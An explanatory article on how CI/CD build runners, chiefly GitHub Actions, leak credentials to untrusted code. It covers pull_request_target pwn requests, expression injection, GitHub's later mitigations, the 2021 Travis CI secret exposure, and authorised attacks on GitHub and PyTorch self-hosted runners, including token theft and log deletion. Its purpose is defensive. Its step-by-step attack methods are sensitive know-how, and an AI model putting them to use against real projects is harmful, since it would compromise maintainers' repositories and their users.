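# CI/CD runners as sandboxes for untrusted code, and how they leak credentials

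## Build runners and the credentials they hold

Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) is the practice of building, testing and publishing software automatically each time its code changes. When a programmer submits a change, a CI/CD service starts a machine, copies the code onto it and runs the commands the project has listed. If the tests pass, the service may then publish the result, for example by uploading a package to a public registry or installing a new version on a company's servers. Publishing requires proof of identity, so the service also stores passwords, access tokens and signing keys, and passes them to the machine that runs the commands.

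A build runner holds credentials worth stealing and also executes code, which in open-source projects often comes from people the maintainers have never met. A sandbox is an environment in which code can run without harming anything outside it. When credentials leak from a runner, either the sandbox failed to contain the code or the credentials were inside the sandbox with it. These cases need different remedies, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a build runs.

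GitHub released its CI/CD service, GitHub Actions, in November 2019. GitLab, Jenkins and CircleCI work in much the same way. A file in the project typically lists the commands, a central server hands each job to a worker machine, and the server supplies stored credentials to the jobs that need them. Names and defaults differ (Jenkins calls the worker an agent). Most public evidence concerns GitHub, largely because outsiders can see more of it. *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Benedetti, Verderame and Merlo, 2022) reported that all of the 100 most-starred repositories on GitHub had adopted Actions by July 2022. Researchers can collect configuration files in bulk from public repositories, along with their whole edit history. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drew on a public corpus of more than 116,000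 such files from over 25,000 repositories. Jenkins servers mostly run inside companies, where outsiders can seldom read the configuration, so a shortage of published Jenkins cases is poor evidence that Jenkins is safer.

### One pull request, from event to log

A project keeps its code and its history in a repository. A stranger who wants to fix a bug copies the repository, edits the copy (called a fork) and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the project's own repository (the base repository).

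When someone opens the pull request, GitHub checks the project's `.github/workflows/` directory for workflow files that list this event as a trigger. A workflow file defines which events start a run and which jobs the run includes. A job is an ordered list of steps. Each step either runs a shell command or calls an action, a reusable component that often comes from a third party.

Ma and colleagues give a typical example of a workflow, with one job of four steps that runs on every push and pull request. The first step calls `actions/checkout`, GitHub's own action for copying the repository's code onto the machine. The second runs a shell command to install a library, and the third runs another to compile the program and run its tests. The fourth uses an action from the company Codecov to upload a report on how much of the code the tests covered.

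GitHub assigns the job to a runner, which is the machine, virtual machine or container that executes it. A program on the runner, called the runner application, receives the job's instructions, downloads the actions and carries out the steps in order. It sends the steps' output to a log, which any signed-in user can open if the repository is public. When the last step ends, the runner application cleans up and GitHub marks the pull request as passed or failed.

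A stranger who opens a pull request gets to run code at the compile-and-test step. Even if the pull request leaves the workflow file alone, it can change the build files and tests that determine what `make check` does. This doesn't require a bug, because a service that tests proposed changes has to run them.

### Hosted and self-hosted runners

By default, jobs run on GitHub's machines, called hosted runners. With one exception, GitHub creates a new virtual machine for each job. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system that shares physical hardware with others but is ordinarily isolated from them. For public repositories, the standard Linux version is free and has four processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. The exception is a cheaper single-processor runner for light tasks, which runs each job in a new container (an isolated group of processes) on a shared virtual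 machine. GitHub denies the container low-level access to the system and stops any job that runs longer than 15 minutes.

A job can do nearly anything inside its virtual machine. According to GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources*, Linux and macOS machines let a job act as administrator without a password, and Windows machines run it as administrator. Builds need this access to install compilers and system libraries. According to *Using GitHub-hosted runners*, also from GitHub's documentation, the steps of a job share one machine and one filesystem. An upload step can therefore read a file written by the test step, or anything else an earlier step left behind.

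A project can instead install the runner application on its own machine, perhaps because it needs unusual hardware or access to an internal network. This self-hosted runner is persistent by default, meaning that it takes one job after another and keeps files and processes between them. The security researcher Adnan Khan, in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (2023), expected many users to keep the default setup, particularly since GitHub showed no large warning when they added a self-hosted runner to a public repository.

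An ephemeral runner takes one job and is then removed. Some owners try to achieve this with a script that destroys the machine after each job, but *Secure use*, GitHub's security guide for Actions, warns that a second job may reach the machine first. Registering the runner with GitHub as ephemeral is reliable because GitHub then assigns it only one job, according to GitHub's *Self-hosted runners*. Registration does not clean the hardware, so if the owner starts the next ephemeral runner on the same uncleaned disk, data from the previous job may still be there.

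### What the credentials can do, and for how long

A secret is a credential, such as a registry password, a signing key or a login for an outside service, that a project stores with GitHub and its workflows refer to by name. The service that issued the credential, not GitHub, determines what it can do. The credential remains valid after the job ends, so a stolen registry password works until its issuer or owner cancels it. GitHub points out that anyone who can write to the repository can read all of its secrets, since that person can write a workflow that uses them. Projects can attach some secrets to a named environment, such as "production", and have GitHub withhold them until a reviewer approves the job.

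GitHub also issues its own credential, a new `GITHUB_TOKEN` for each job. The token works only on the repository that contains the workflow, and lets steps do things such as post a comment or publish a release. Depending on settings, its permissions range from only reading the repository's content to doing roughly what a collaborator with write access can. A workflow that declares no permissions gets the default that the project or its organisation has chosen. The token expires when the job finishes, or, if the job is still running, after six hours on a hosted runner and 24 hours on a self-hosted one.

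Short-lived tokens offer less protection than they appear to. GitHub's *Compromised runners*, which describes what an attacker can do from inside a job, notes that an attacker can automate the theft and use the token within a fraction of a second. Expiry limits how long the attacker keeps access, but publishing a malicious release takes only a moment.

Because the `GITHUB_TOKEN` only gives access to one repository, projects that need to reach others often store a personal access token as a secret, which authenticates as a particular GitHub user. A "classic" token gives access to every repository the user can reach, both in organisations and in their own account, and GitHub advises never using one in a workflow. The newer fine-grained kind can be limited to chosen repositories. Both kinds still work after the job ends, until someone revokes them or they reach their expiry date, if they have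 one. A classic token is far more useful to a thief, because one careless workflow in a minor repository can expose all the others the user can reach.

A workflow that deploys to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud also needs a credential there, traditionally a long-lived key created with the cloud provider and copied into a GitHub secret. OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity to another service, removes the need for this stored copy. In the process that GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes, the project's administrator tells the cloud provider, before any job runs, which workflows may take on which role. During the job, a step requests an OIDC token from GitHub. The token is a signed statement of the job's identity, including its repository, its branch and the event that started it. The step sends the token to the cloud provider, which checks it against the administrator's rule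 and, if they match, returns an access token for the cloud.

GitHub's sample OIDC token expires 300 seconds after it is issued. A job exchanges its OIDC token for a cloud access token, which GitHub describes as lasting for a single job, although the cloud provider issues it and controls when it expires. Some package registries accept the same exchange in place of a password. OIDC removes the permanent key that a thief could use a month later, but malicious code in a job with permission to request these tokens can still request one, and attackers have published malware this way.

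### Where credentials lie during a job

Once a job starts, its credentials are ordinary data on the computer running it. They are often in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This is the usual way to give a secret to a command. The command and any program it starts can read these variables, and a single instruction can print them all.

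Secrets also end up in script files. Before running a shell step, the runner application writes the commands to a temporary file. If the workflow's author put a secret directly into the command, the file contains the secret's value, which GitHub notes is accessible on disk.

By default, `actions/checkout` saves the token it used to fetch the repository so that later steps can run Git commands without logging in again. Before version 6, it wrote the token to `.git/config`, a settings file inside the copied repository. Since version 6, it has used a separate file in the runner's temporary directory. zizmor's *Audit Rules*, the manual for a program that scans workflows for weaknesses, describes the new location as less risky because a step that packages the whole project folder for download no longer includes the token by accident. The move changes little for hostile code in the job, since both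 files are on the same disk. A project can disable this behavior with one setting. Otherwise, according to GitHub's *Checkout v7*, the token stays until the cleanup at the end of the job, after the tests have run.

A tool that logs in to a service may also save the credential in the home directory. If a step passes a secret as a command-line argument, the secret appears in the machine's list of running processes.

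The runner application also holds the job's secrets in memory so that it can pass them to steps. GitHub removes the secrets that the workflow does not mention, but acknowledges that a determined attacker can extract the rest, along with the `GITHUB_TOKEN`. Hosted runners give every job administrator rights, and an administrator on Linux can read the memory of other processes. Code in a test step may therefore be able to read a secret meant only for a later upload step. In its security guide, GitHub gives a broader warning that one compromised action would have access to every secret in the repository. The narrower warning fits the mechanism better, since there is no reason to send the runner a secret that no workflow file mentions, but a project would be unwise to rely on unmentioned secrets being safe.

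### Hidden in the log, readable by the code

A job can read its secrets even though GitHub replaces them with asterisks in the log. The runner application masks the text that steps print, mostly by searching for exact matches of values registered as secrets. It misses a secret that a tool has encoded or reformatted, or a new credential that a step derived from an old one, unless the workflow author registers the new value too. GitHub recommends against storing structured data as one secret because a single field printed from it would not match the stored value.

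Better matching in log redaction would help prevent accidental leaks, such as an error message that contains a password. It would not stop hostile code, which has the secret before any filter runs and can send it over the network without printing it. GitHub states that log redaction is "not a true security boundary".

### Two boundaries

When people call a runner isolated, they often mean one of two boundaries. The machine boundary separates a job from the host computer and other jobs. The credential boundary separates untrusted code from the credentials used in the same job.

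A new virtual machine provides the machine boundary. In its security guide, GitHub promises that code on a hosted runner cannot persist there or reach "more information than was placed in this environment during the bootstrap process". That promise is strong, but it doesn't cover the credential boundary, because the job's tokens and secrets are part of what GitHub placed there. If a test in a pull request reads the saved token from disk and sends it to another server, the thief has the token even though the virtual machine worked as intended and GitHub destroyed it on schedule.

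GitHub does not guarantee that a self-hosted runner gives each job a clean machine. It recommends almost never using one with a public repository, since anyone can open a pull request that may run code on the machine. The machine may hold its owner's private keys or sit on a network with sensitive services. If it keeps its state between jobs, code from a job with no secrets can remain there and take the secrets of a later job. An organisation that shares a runner among its repositories extends that risk to all of them.

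The credential boundary comes from deciding which jobs receive credentials, not from any setting on the virtual machine. A workflow author can run the tests in one job and publish from another, giving credentials only to the publishing job. On hosted runners, the two jobs run on separate machines, so untrusted code in the tests can't reach those credentials, at least until the publishing job loads a file that the testing job produced. GitHub makes a similar decision for every project when it starts a job for a pull request from a fork. The job gets a read-only token and no secrets under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, but it gets the base repository's token and secrets under `pull_request_target`. For this reason, GitHub (2026) changed `actions/checkout` in June 2026 to refuse, by default, to fetch a fork's code into a `pull_request_target` job.

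## How GitHub treats code from outsiders

GitHub publishes the rules that decide what a stranger's pull request can reach. These rules are good evidence of what an outsider can do without bypassing any protections, but they don't measure how many projects are exposed or how many attackers have noticed. GitHub revised several of the rules between December 2025 and the end of 2026, so an intrusion from 2024 happened under looser rules than today's.

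### Two triggers with similar names

The `pull_request` and `pull_request_target` triggers both start a workflow when someone opens a pull request or adds commits to it. They differ in whose workflow file GitHub runs, and their other differences follow from that.

Under `pull_request`, according to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the workflow file comes from the pull request's merge commit, which is the version of the project that would exist if the maintainers accepted the change. An outsider can therefore rewrite the workflow as well as the code it tests, which is why GitHub withholds secrets from the run. (A pull request from a branch inside the base repository does get secrets, because anyone who can create a branch there already has write access.)

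Under `pull_request_target`, the workflow file comes from the base repository's default branch, which an outsider cannot edit. A plain `actions/checkout` step fetches that branch too. Since only the project's own code runs, GitHub trusts the run as much as one triggered by a collaborator's push.

| | `pull_request` from a fork | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file | The pull request's version, which the outsider can edit | The default branch's version (before December 8, 2025, the version on whichever branch the pull request was aimed at) |
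| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Read-only | Read and write, unless the project restricts it |
| Secrets | None | The repository's and the organisation's |
| Cache | Read and write, with writes kept apart from the default branch | Read-only on the default branch (before June 26, 2026, read and write) |
| Maintainer's approval | Sometimes required | Not required |

The cache stores files from one run, such as downloaded libraries, so that later runs can reuse them. According to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), GitHub made the change in June because a `pull_request_target` run could save a file that a more trusted workflow later restored and executed. Attackers had already used this route to publish malware.

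With default settings, both triggers are reasonably safe on a hosted runner, because one runs outsiders' code without credentials and the other has credentials but doesn't run outsiders' code.

### Why the privileged trigger exists

Before August 2020, a project could not easily use Actions to label a pull request from a fork, because labeling requires write access to the base repository and the job's token was read-only. GitHub (2020) introduced the `pull_request_target` trigger so that a maintainer's workflow could "safely comment on or label a pull request". GitHub Security Lab, the company's security research team, compares the trigger to the way a website can relax a browser's default separation between sites. The Lab says the trigger is meant for pull requests that do not need "dangerous processing", such as building or running their contents.

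Labelling, sorting, commenting and posting a status check under the project's own identity all fit that description. A workflow can do these from the pull request's title, author and list of changed files, without downloading code from the fork.

Many maintainers instead want to run a contributor's tests when the tests need a credential, for instance to download libraries from a private registry. GitHub's current guide to the trigger says that some workflows need to check out fork code with elevated trust and that this is "why pull_request_target was created in the first place", which is hard to reconcile with the 2020 announcement. The guide also says that a workflow must only inspect such code as data and never execute it, yet one of its examples is generating a coverage report, which ordinarily means running the tests. A maintainer could conclude from the guide that GitHub created the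 trigger for the dangerous practice of running fork code with elevated trust.

### A vulnerable workflow, line by line

The workflow below follows a pattern GitHub Security Lab drew from vulnerabilities it had reported to real projects. Until July 2026, GitHub would run it as written.

```yaml
on: pull_request_target
jobs:
  check:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - name: Fetch the proposed change
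        uses: actions/checkout@v5
        with:
          ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
      - name: Run the tests
        run: make check
```

`on: pull_request_target` starts the workflow when anyone with a GitHub account opens or updates a pull request, and gives the job the base repository's token. Some harmless workflows, such as ones that label pull requests, use the same trigger.

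`runs-on: ubuntu-latest` selects one of GitHub's hosted runners, so the job starts on a clean machine.

`uses: actions/checkout@v5` copies code onto that machine. With no further instruction it would copy the default branch, which the maintainers control.

`ref:` names the commit to fetch instead. The expression in double braces stands for the newest commit on the outsider's branch. Fetching a commit only puts files on the disk, and there might be a good reason to do it, such as comparing two versions.

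`run: make check` starts `make`, a program that runs commands from a file called a Makefile in the current folder. The maintainers wrote `make check`, but the Makefile is now the outsider's, so the outsider chooses the commands.

Those commands run on a machine that holds a token for the project's repository. GitHub Security Lab calls the workflow vulnerable even though it never mentions a secret, because the token is in the machine's memory and usually on its disk. If the token has its full permissions, an outsider who steals it can change the project's code. If a later step in the job uses a registry password, the outsider's commands might be able to take that too.

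The outsider's code stayed inside the runner, but the workflow's author exposed the project's token to it by putting the token and the outsider's Makefile in the same job. Each line needed to do this uses a documented feature.

Either of two small edits would make the workflow safe. Changing the trigger to `pull_request` gives the stranger's commands only a read-only token. Removing the `ref:` line makes the job test the project's existing code instead of the proposed change; GitHub Security Lab found projects that had left the line out by mistake, and describes their workflows as broken but not vulnerable. Fiedler and Larson (2026), who work on security for the Python Software Foundation, discuss several compromises of Python packages in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*. They reject the idea that the maintainers were careless, since "the unsafe version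 is one line away from the safe one". Their judgment fits the example above, where a reviewer who checked each line against GitHub's documentation would have found nothing forbidden.

It can also be hard to tell whether a workflow executes the code it fetches. Installing a JavaScript package with `npm install` can run scripts chosen by the package's author before any build begins. GitHub Security Lab lists searching the files, comparing versions and reformatting the code as uses that are not necessarily vulnerable. Searching and comparing are fairly safe, but reformatting is riskier because many formatters load settings or plug-ins from the project folder, and GitHub's guide warns that configuration files can run an attacker's code.

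### The same mistake with other triggers

Any trigger that gives a job credentials can lead to a pwn request, an attack in which a privileged workflow fetches and runs an outsider's code. The `issue_comment` trigger starts a workflow when someone comments on an issue or a pull request, and the job gets the repository's token and secrets. Fiedler and Larson describe projects where a comment such as `/test` makes the workflow fetch the pull request and run its code. If the workflow does not check who wrote the comment, an outsider can open a pull request and then start the test by commenting on it.

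GitHub introduced another trigger, `workflow_run`, together with `pull_request_target`. It starts one workflow after another has finished, and it was meant for projects that need to run untrusted code and then use a credential. In the arrangement GitHub Security Lab recommends, a `pull_request` workflow builds and tests the outsider's code without secrets and saves the results as an artifact, a file that GitHub stores after the run ends. A `workflow_run` workflow from the default branch then starts on a different machine, with secrets and a writable token. It downloads the artifact and posts the results as a comment.

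This keeps the outsider's code away from the credentials as long as the second workflow treats the artifact as data. The Lab's sample passes only the pull request's number and converts it to a numeric value before using it. An outsider could forge the number and make the comment appear on the wrong pull request, but that wouldn't leak credentials. If the artifact were a compiled program and the second workflow ran it, the outsider's code would have access to the secrets. The same applies to a script or configuration file inside the artifact.

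#### Expression injection

An outsider can also get commands into a privileged job without supplying any code files, if the workflow pastes the outsider's text into a shell script. Consider this step, which is meant to print the title of a pull request:

```yaml
- run: echo "Received ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
```

GitHub Actions replaces the expression in double braces with the actual title before passing the line to the shell. The shell receives a single piece of text, with nothing marking which part the maintainer wrote. The quotation marks in the workflow don't make this safe, because the title can contain a quotation mark that ends the quoted phrase, and the shell then reads whatever follows as a new command.

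Outsiders control the text of branch names, comments and pull request descriptions. In April 2026, according to Fiedler and Larson, an attacker commented on a pull request to the Python project `elementary-data`, whose workflow put comment text straight into a shell script. The commands in the comment ran with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used the token to add a malicious file and a release tag, and the project's release process then published the result.

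Expression injection gives an outsider very little under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger on a fresh hosted runner, because they can already run code there and the job has no secrets. It matters in jobs with credentials, and maintainers can be exposed to it even if they never fetch code from forks.

### The approval rule

In April 2021, after people began opening pull requests to mine cryptocurrency on GitHub's free machines, GitHub (2021) started requiring a collaborator with write access to approve the workflows on a first-time contributor's pull request before they run. In July, GitHub (2021) gave maintainers more settings for deciding when approval is needed. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* describes controls for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise. GitHub deletes runs that have waited for approval for more than 30 days.

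By default, the approval rule exempts people who have contributed before. Once maintainers have accepted one change from an outsider, even a spelling correction, that person's later pull requests can run without prior review. This was a sensible compromise against cryptocurrency miners, who need many accounts and would find it tedious to get a change accepted from each one. It protects much less against someone targeting a particular project, and researchers used the exemption in an authorised attack on PyTorch.

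Approval does not apply to `pull_request_target` workflows, which run automatically (The Hacker News, 2026). The rule can therefore stop a run that has no secrets while letting through one that has them. GitHub made the rule to prevent cryptocurrency mining, and a workflow from the project's default branch is unlikely to do that, so GitHub had no need to hold it back. Although GitHub did not design approval to protect self-hosted runners, it may be the only barrier there between an outsider's code and the owner's machine.

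In July 2026, GitHub began automatically holding public-repository runs that it identifies as potentially malicious (GitHub, 2026). A collaborator with write access must release each held run from a logged-in browser session, so someone who has stolen only an access token should not be able to release it. Maintainers do not have to turn the feature on.

### From warnings to refusals

For several years, GitHub mostly dealt with pwn requests by warning people. GitHub Security Lab advised maintainers to use `pull_request` for jobs that needed no credentials, and to split jobs that did need them between two workflows. As a stopgap, it suggested running the privileged workflow only after a maintainer had added a label such as "safe to test". The Lab acknowledged that an outsider could still push new commits after the maintainer added the label but before the job started, so the job might run code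 that nobody had reviewed.

Fixing a vulnerable workflow on a project's main branch did not always remove the vulnerability. An outsider chooses which branch of the base repository a pull request proposes to change, and GitHub used to take the `pull_request_target` workflow from that branch. If a forgotten release branch still had the old version, an outsider could run it by opening a pull request against that branch. GitHub acknowledged in *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (November 7, 2025) that attackers had exploited workflows this way after developers believed they had fixed them. Since December 8, 2025, GitHub has always taken the workflow from the latest commit on the default branch.

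The same notice changed how GitHub protects secrets attached to an environment, such as "production". A project can reserve those secrets for jobs on certain branches. For pull requests, GitHub had been checking the name of the proposed branch, which the outsider chooses when the branch is in a fork. It now checks the reference that the job runs on. The maintainers had chosen a risky trigger, but GitHub was partly responsible for both faults because its rules undermined precautions that looked sound.

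#### What the new checkout refuses

Version 7 of `actions/checkout`, which GitHub released on June 18, 2026, refuses to fetch a fork's code into a `pull_request_target` job. It also refuses in a `workflow_run` job if a pull request event started the earlier workflow. The action stops if the requested repository is the fork, or if the requested commit is the head of the fork's pull request or its merge commit. The `ref:` line in the vulnerable workflow above now makes the job fail before it reaches `make check`.

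GitHub planned to add the refusal to older supported versions on July 16. Griffiths, who writes a newsletter for developers, gives the actual date as July 20, and GitHub (2026) listed the backport among its shipped changes on July 28. A workflow that refers to `actions/checkout@v5` gets the newest version 5 release, so it picked up the refusal without any edit. Pinning a workflow to the hash of one exact release protects it from a tampered action, but it also kept out this security fix, so projects that pin this way have to make the upgrade themselves.

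Version 7 of the checkout action only restricts what that action downloads. A shell step can still fetch the outsider's branch with `git fetch` or GitHub's command-line tool. A privileged workflow can still download an artifact and run it, or check out an unrelated, unvetted repository. GitHub also left `issue_comment` workflows outside the restriction. Version 7 doesn't prevent expression injection, which involves no checkout, so the workflow that compromised `elementary-data` would have been just as exposed with it installed.

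Maintainers can opt out by setting `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout: true` on the checkout step. GitHub chose the name so that reviewers and scanning programs would notice it, but the name doesn't reduce the risk. A maintainer whose builds have suddenly stopped working may well add the setting just to fix them.

#### Blocking the trigger itself

On the day it released version 7, GitHub (2026) also introduced policies that control which events may start workflows and who may trigger them. An organisation can use these policies to forbid `pull_request_target` in all its repositories, whatever their workflow files contain. GitHub then made this ban the default for public repositories. According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), it moved the starting date from November 2 to December 2 and scheduled two-hour trials on November 9 and 16, during which affected runs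 would fail with an error.

The default block covers dangerous workflows and also the labelling workflows for which GitHub created the trigger. A project can keep a workflow by writing a policy that allows that file. Private and internal repositories are exempt, as is GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies install on their own machines. Public repositories that already have an applicable event policy keep it. GitHub described the block as applying only to `pull_request_target`, which leaves `issue_comment` and `workflow_run` unchanged.

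Blocking the trigger is less selective than changing the checkout action, but it covers more cases because it works regardless of how the workflow obtains the outsider's code, including through a `git fetch` in a shell step. But once a maintainer has allowed a workflow, the event policy does not make its steps safe. Fiedler and Larson reported in November 2026 that the Python Software Foundation, even with staff assigned to the work, still had a few repositories to convert before it could apply its own policy throughout the `python` organisation.

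### When the service itself is at fault

In September 2021, Travis CI, a competing service, gave secrets to builds of fork pull requests. *CVE-2021-41077*, the fault's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, covers certain builds from September 3 to September 10. Someone who forked a public repository could obtain the original project's signing keys, passwords and access tokens by printing files during a build. According to the entry, customers had not configured this sharing in `.travis.yml`, the equivalent of a workflow file.

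Conda-forge, which distributes scientific software, was one of the affected projects. According to *Travis CI Security Incident* (Becker, 2021), one of its developers found on September 9 that builds from fork pull requests were uploading packages to the project's public channel, even though those builds should not have had the credential to do so. The project's logs showed that this had been happening since about September 3. Becker knew of no attacker who had used the fault against conda-forge.

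Travis CI confirmed in its advisory that a fork's pull request could obtain the original repository's secrets, but said that patches starting on September 3 had resolved the problem. That date is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, in which builds still received secrets several days later, and it looks more like the day the exposure began. Péter Szilágyi, an Ethereum developer quoted by The Hacker News (2021), said that the company silently fixed the fault on September 10 after three days of pressure from several projects.

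Travis CI published its bulletin on September 13. The bulletin did not mention the vulnerability's identifying number, and it advised customers that replacing secrets regularly was good practice for everyone (The Register, 2021). Travis CI also stressed that secrets remained encrypted in its database, but that offers little reassurance because a build receives them decrypted. The company said it had found no evidence of abuse, which is weak evidence that none occurred. Programs in a build read their environment variables all the time, so someone could have copied a password that way without leaving anything unusual in Travis CI's records.

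As with a pwn request, untrusted code and credentials ended up on the same machine, and the attacker did not need to escape from it. The maintainer of a vulnerable GitHub workflow can find and change the line that caused the problem, but Travis CI's customers had no such line to change. If strangers had forked their public repositories, the safest course was to replace every secret that a build might have received during those eight days.

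## Authorised attacks on self-hosted runners at GitHub and PyTorch

In the Travis CI fault, one build held both a stranger's code and the project's credentials. On a persistent self-hosted runner, a stranger's job can leave behind a running program that reads the credentials of a later job.

In the summer of 2023, security researchers attacked self-hosted runners at GitHub and at PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. They worked under bug bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders to find and report weaknesses within set limits. Nearly everything public about the attacks comes from the researchers, who stood to gain money and conference talks from a dramatic result. But GitHub and Meta both paid for the reports, so the researchers' account isn't the only evidence for the central findings.

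### A one-character fix at GitHub

GitHub creates its hosted runners from images, which are disk templates with an operating system and common tools installed. The scripts that build the images are in a public repository, `actions/runner-images`. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* reports that from February to July 2023, GitHub ran some of this repository's jobs on persistent self-hosted runners, against its own advice to customers, and kept the default approval setting.

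Adnan Khan had already used a self-hosted runner to break into a company during an authorised test in 2022. Khan had also helped write Gato, a program that finds such runners by reading public workflow files and logs. According to Khan's *BlackHat 2024 and DEF CON 32 Preview* (2024), an earlier line of research had stalled until Khan returned to it and asked, "What if I fixed a typo?" Under the default approval rule, one accepted typo fix would let Khan's later workflows run without approval.

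According to *Self Hosted GitHub Runners*, Khan and Stawinski's slides for the 2024 Black Hat security conference, Khan created a new GitHub account on July 17, 2023, and proposed a one-character correction the next day. GitHub's staff merged it on July 20.

On July 21, Khan opened another pull request, which changed the workflow that checks file formatting. The original workflow used a hosted runner. Khan changed it to send three jobs to the group of self-hosted machines that built Ubuntu and Windows images, and three to the group that built macOS images. GitHub sent the jobs there because it chooses the runner based on the pull request's version of the workflow file. A project therefore can't protect a self-hosted runner just by leaving it out of the workflows that test outsiders' code.

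Khan's jobs installed a second copy of GitHub's runner application on the machines and connected it to a private repository that Khan controlled. Khan could then send commands to GitHub's machines by starting workflows in that repository. On the Linux machine, Khan had put the second copy in the project's working folder by mistake, and the next build deleted it when it cleaned that folder. The copy on the macOS machine survived because the cleanup at the start of a job covers only the working folder and doesn't stop programs that are already running.

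Khan had timed the pull request to come shortly before a scheduled nightly build. When the build began, Khan read the `GITHUB_TOKEN` that `actions/checkout` had saved to disk. The token had write access to the repository. Khan first used it to delete the logs of the pull request's own runs, so a maintainer checking the run history afterwards would have found no trace of them. GitHub did not detect the intrusion.

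The build's temporary script files also contained secrets, including an administrator's login for vCenter, the software that managed virtual machines in GitHub's private macOS cloud. Khan checked that vCenter's login page was reachable from the runner but did not log in. Khan reported the weakness on July 22. GitHub started making fixes, and Khan gave up access on July 26 after five days on the network. In November, GitHub closed the report as a critical misconfiguration and paid $20,000.

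Khan also worked out a way to change the repository's main branch but did not try it. The stolen token could start another workflow, which used a GitHub employee's personal access token to approve pull requests. An attacker who took the personal access token could have approved and merged a malicious change. Khan thought GitHub would probably not have noticed a small change before the next weekly release of the images.

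It is less clear whether an attacker could have tampered with the images directly during a build. Khan writes in *Welcome to my blog* (2023) that only GitHub knows whether it copied these builds to the machines its customers use or made the production images in a separate process. Khan showed that a stranger could get a write token and an administrator's password, but never tested whether they could poison an image. A poisoned image would have been far worse, because every job on a hosted runner would have started on a new virtual machine that was already compromised.

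### PyTorch: from a typo to root

Khan and John Stawinski, a colleague at the security company Praetorian, then looked for the same weakness elsewhere. They worked in their spare time and chose organisations with bug bounties. PyTorch was one of their first targets. Meta created it and still handled its vulnerability reports, although the project had moved to the Linux Foundation.

PyTorch had more than 70 workflows and typically started over ten runs an hour. Stawinski and Khan could plan most of the attack from public information. Gato found several persistent self-hosted runners. The pull request history showed that workflows from earlier contributors had run without approval, which suggested that PyTorch used the default approval setting. The workflow files also contained the names of the secrets they used, including Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys and GitHub personal access tokens.

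The pair became contributors by correcting a typo in a documentation file. They then opened a draft pull request with a modified workflow that ran on two self-hosted Linux machines with different processors and one self-hosted Windows machine. As in the attack on GitHub, the workflow installed a second runner application under their control. A test command confirmed that they had root (full administrator) rights on a Linux runner.

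Before reporting the problem, the pair decided to find out how much access they could gain from one machine. Companies had often given vague answers to reports of code running on a self-hosted runner, because the consequences were unclear, and the pair wanted Meta to take their report seriously.

They waited for PyTorch to run one of its own workflows on the compromised runner, then copied that job's `GITHUB_TOKEN` from the disk. The token had extensive write permissions. They deleted the logs of their pull request and, as proof of access, added Stawinski's name to the title of the PyTorch 2.0.1 release on GitHub. They could have used the same token to attach a malicious program to the release.

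The token's expiry hardly slowed them down, because another job with another token would soon arrive on the same machine.

### Secrets on a machine they had not entered

The personal access tokens were harder to reach. PyTorch used two of them in a weekly workflow that ran only on a GitHub-hosted runner, so a program waiting on a self-hosted runner would never have access to them.

Stawinski and Khan got the two secrets by changing the code that PyTorch's workflow ran on the hosted runner, without breaking into the runner itself. The stolen `GITHUB_TOKEN` let them create branches and start workflows. GitHub does not let such a token edit workflow files, but the weekly workflow relied on a script stored elsewhere in the repository. They created a branch with an altered version of that script and started the workflow on that branch. The workflow file still referenced the two secrets, so GitHub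 supplied them and the altered script could read them. The script encrypted the secrets and printed them to the log in a form only the researchers could decrypt.

The hosted runner isolated the job from other jobs, as designed, but PyTorch had stored the tokens as ordinary repository secrets. GitHub gives such secrets to any branch's version of a workflow that requests them, so anyone who could write to a branch and start a workflow could get the tokens. If PyTorch had attached the secrets to an environment restricted to its main branch, GitHub would have withheld them from the researchers' branch.

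The two tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories in the PyTorch organisation, many of them private, with administrator rights over several. A `GITHUB_TOKEN` from one repository had led to credentials for the whole organisation. The tokens belonged to different automated accounts, and existing pull requests suggested that one account could propose a change to PyTorch's main branch and the other could approve it. The researchers did not try this, but Praetorian's *Grand theft actions abusing self hosted GitHub runners*, the summary of a later conference talk, states without qualification that they could add code directly to the main branch.

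They used a similar method to steal a set of AWS keys. The keys let them list the files in PyTorch's storage, including releases, and also gave permission to upload new ones. They did not know which download sites took releases from that storage, so they could not say how many users a replaced file would have reached. They left several other keys and tokens alone and wrote their report.

### The settings that combined

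Neither attack needed a flaw in the runner software. The outsiders' jobs had no secrets, the background programs ran as ordinary processes, and GitHub's servers accepted the stolen tokens because they were valid. In their slides, Khan and Stawinski put "vulnerability" in quotation marks and describe it as a combination of default workflow approval, a persistent runner on a public repository, and a token or secret with too much access, each only a gap in "best practices" by itself.

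Several of the conditions were defaults, and a project could have all of them without changing a setting:

| Setting | What happened in 2023 | What it gave the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a runner | By default, any workflow in the repository could use it, including one from a fork | A pull request could ask for the self-hosted machine |
| Approval | By default, earlier contributors did not need it | One accepted typo fix removed the barrier |
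| State between jobs | By default, files and processes remained | A program could wait for a job with credentials |
| `actions/checkout` | By default, it left the job's token on disk | Reading one file was enough to take the token |
| Permissions of the `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Set by the project or the workflow; both projects had jobs with write access | Control over logs and a route to further secrets |

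Owners chose to connect self-hosted runners to public repositories, although GitHub advised against it. Since March 2022, GitHub had also let organisations limit a group of runners to chosen workflows, though Khan found this hard to configure. GitHub's own engineers made the same mistake with a public repository that was central to the company's business, which suggests that a warning in the documentation was not enough.

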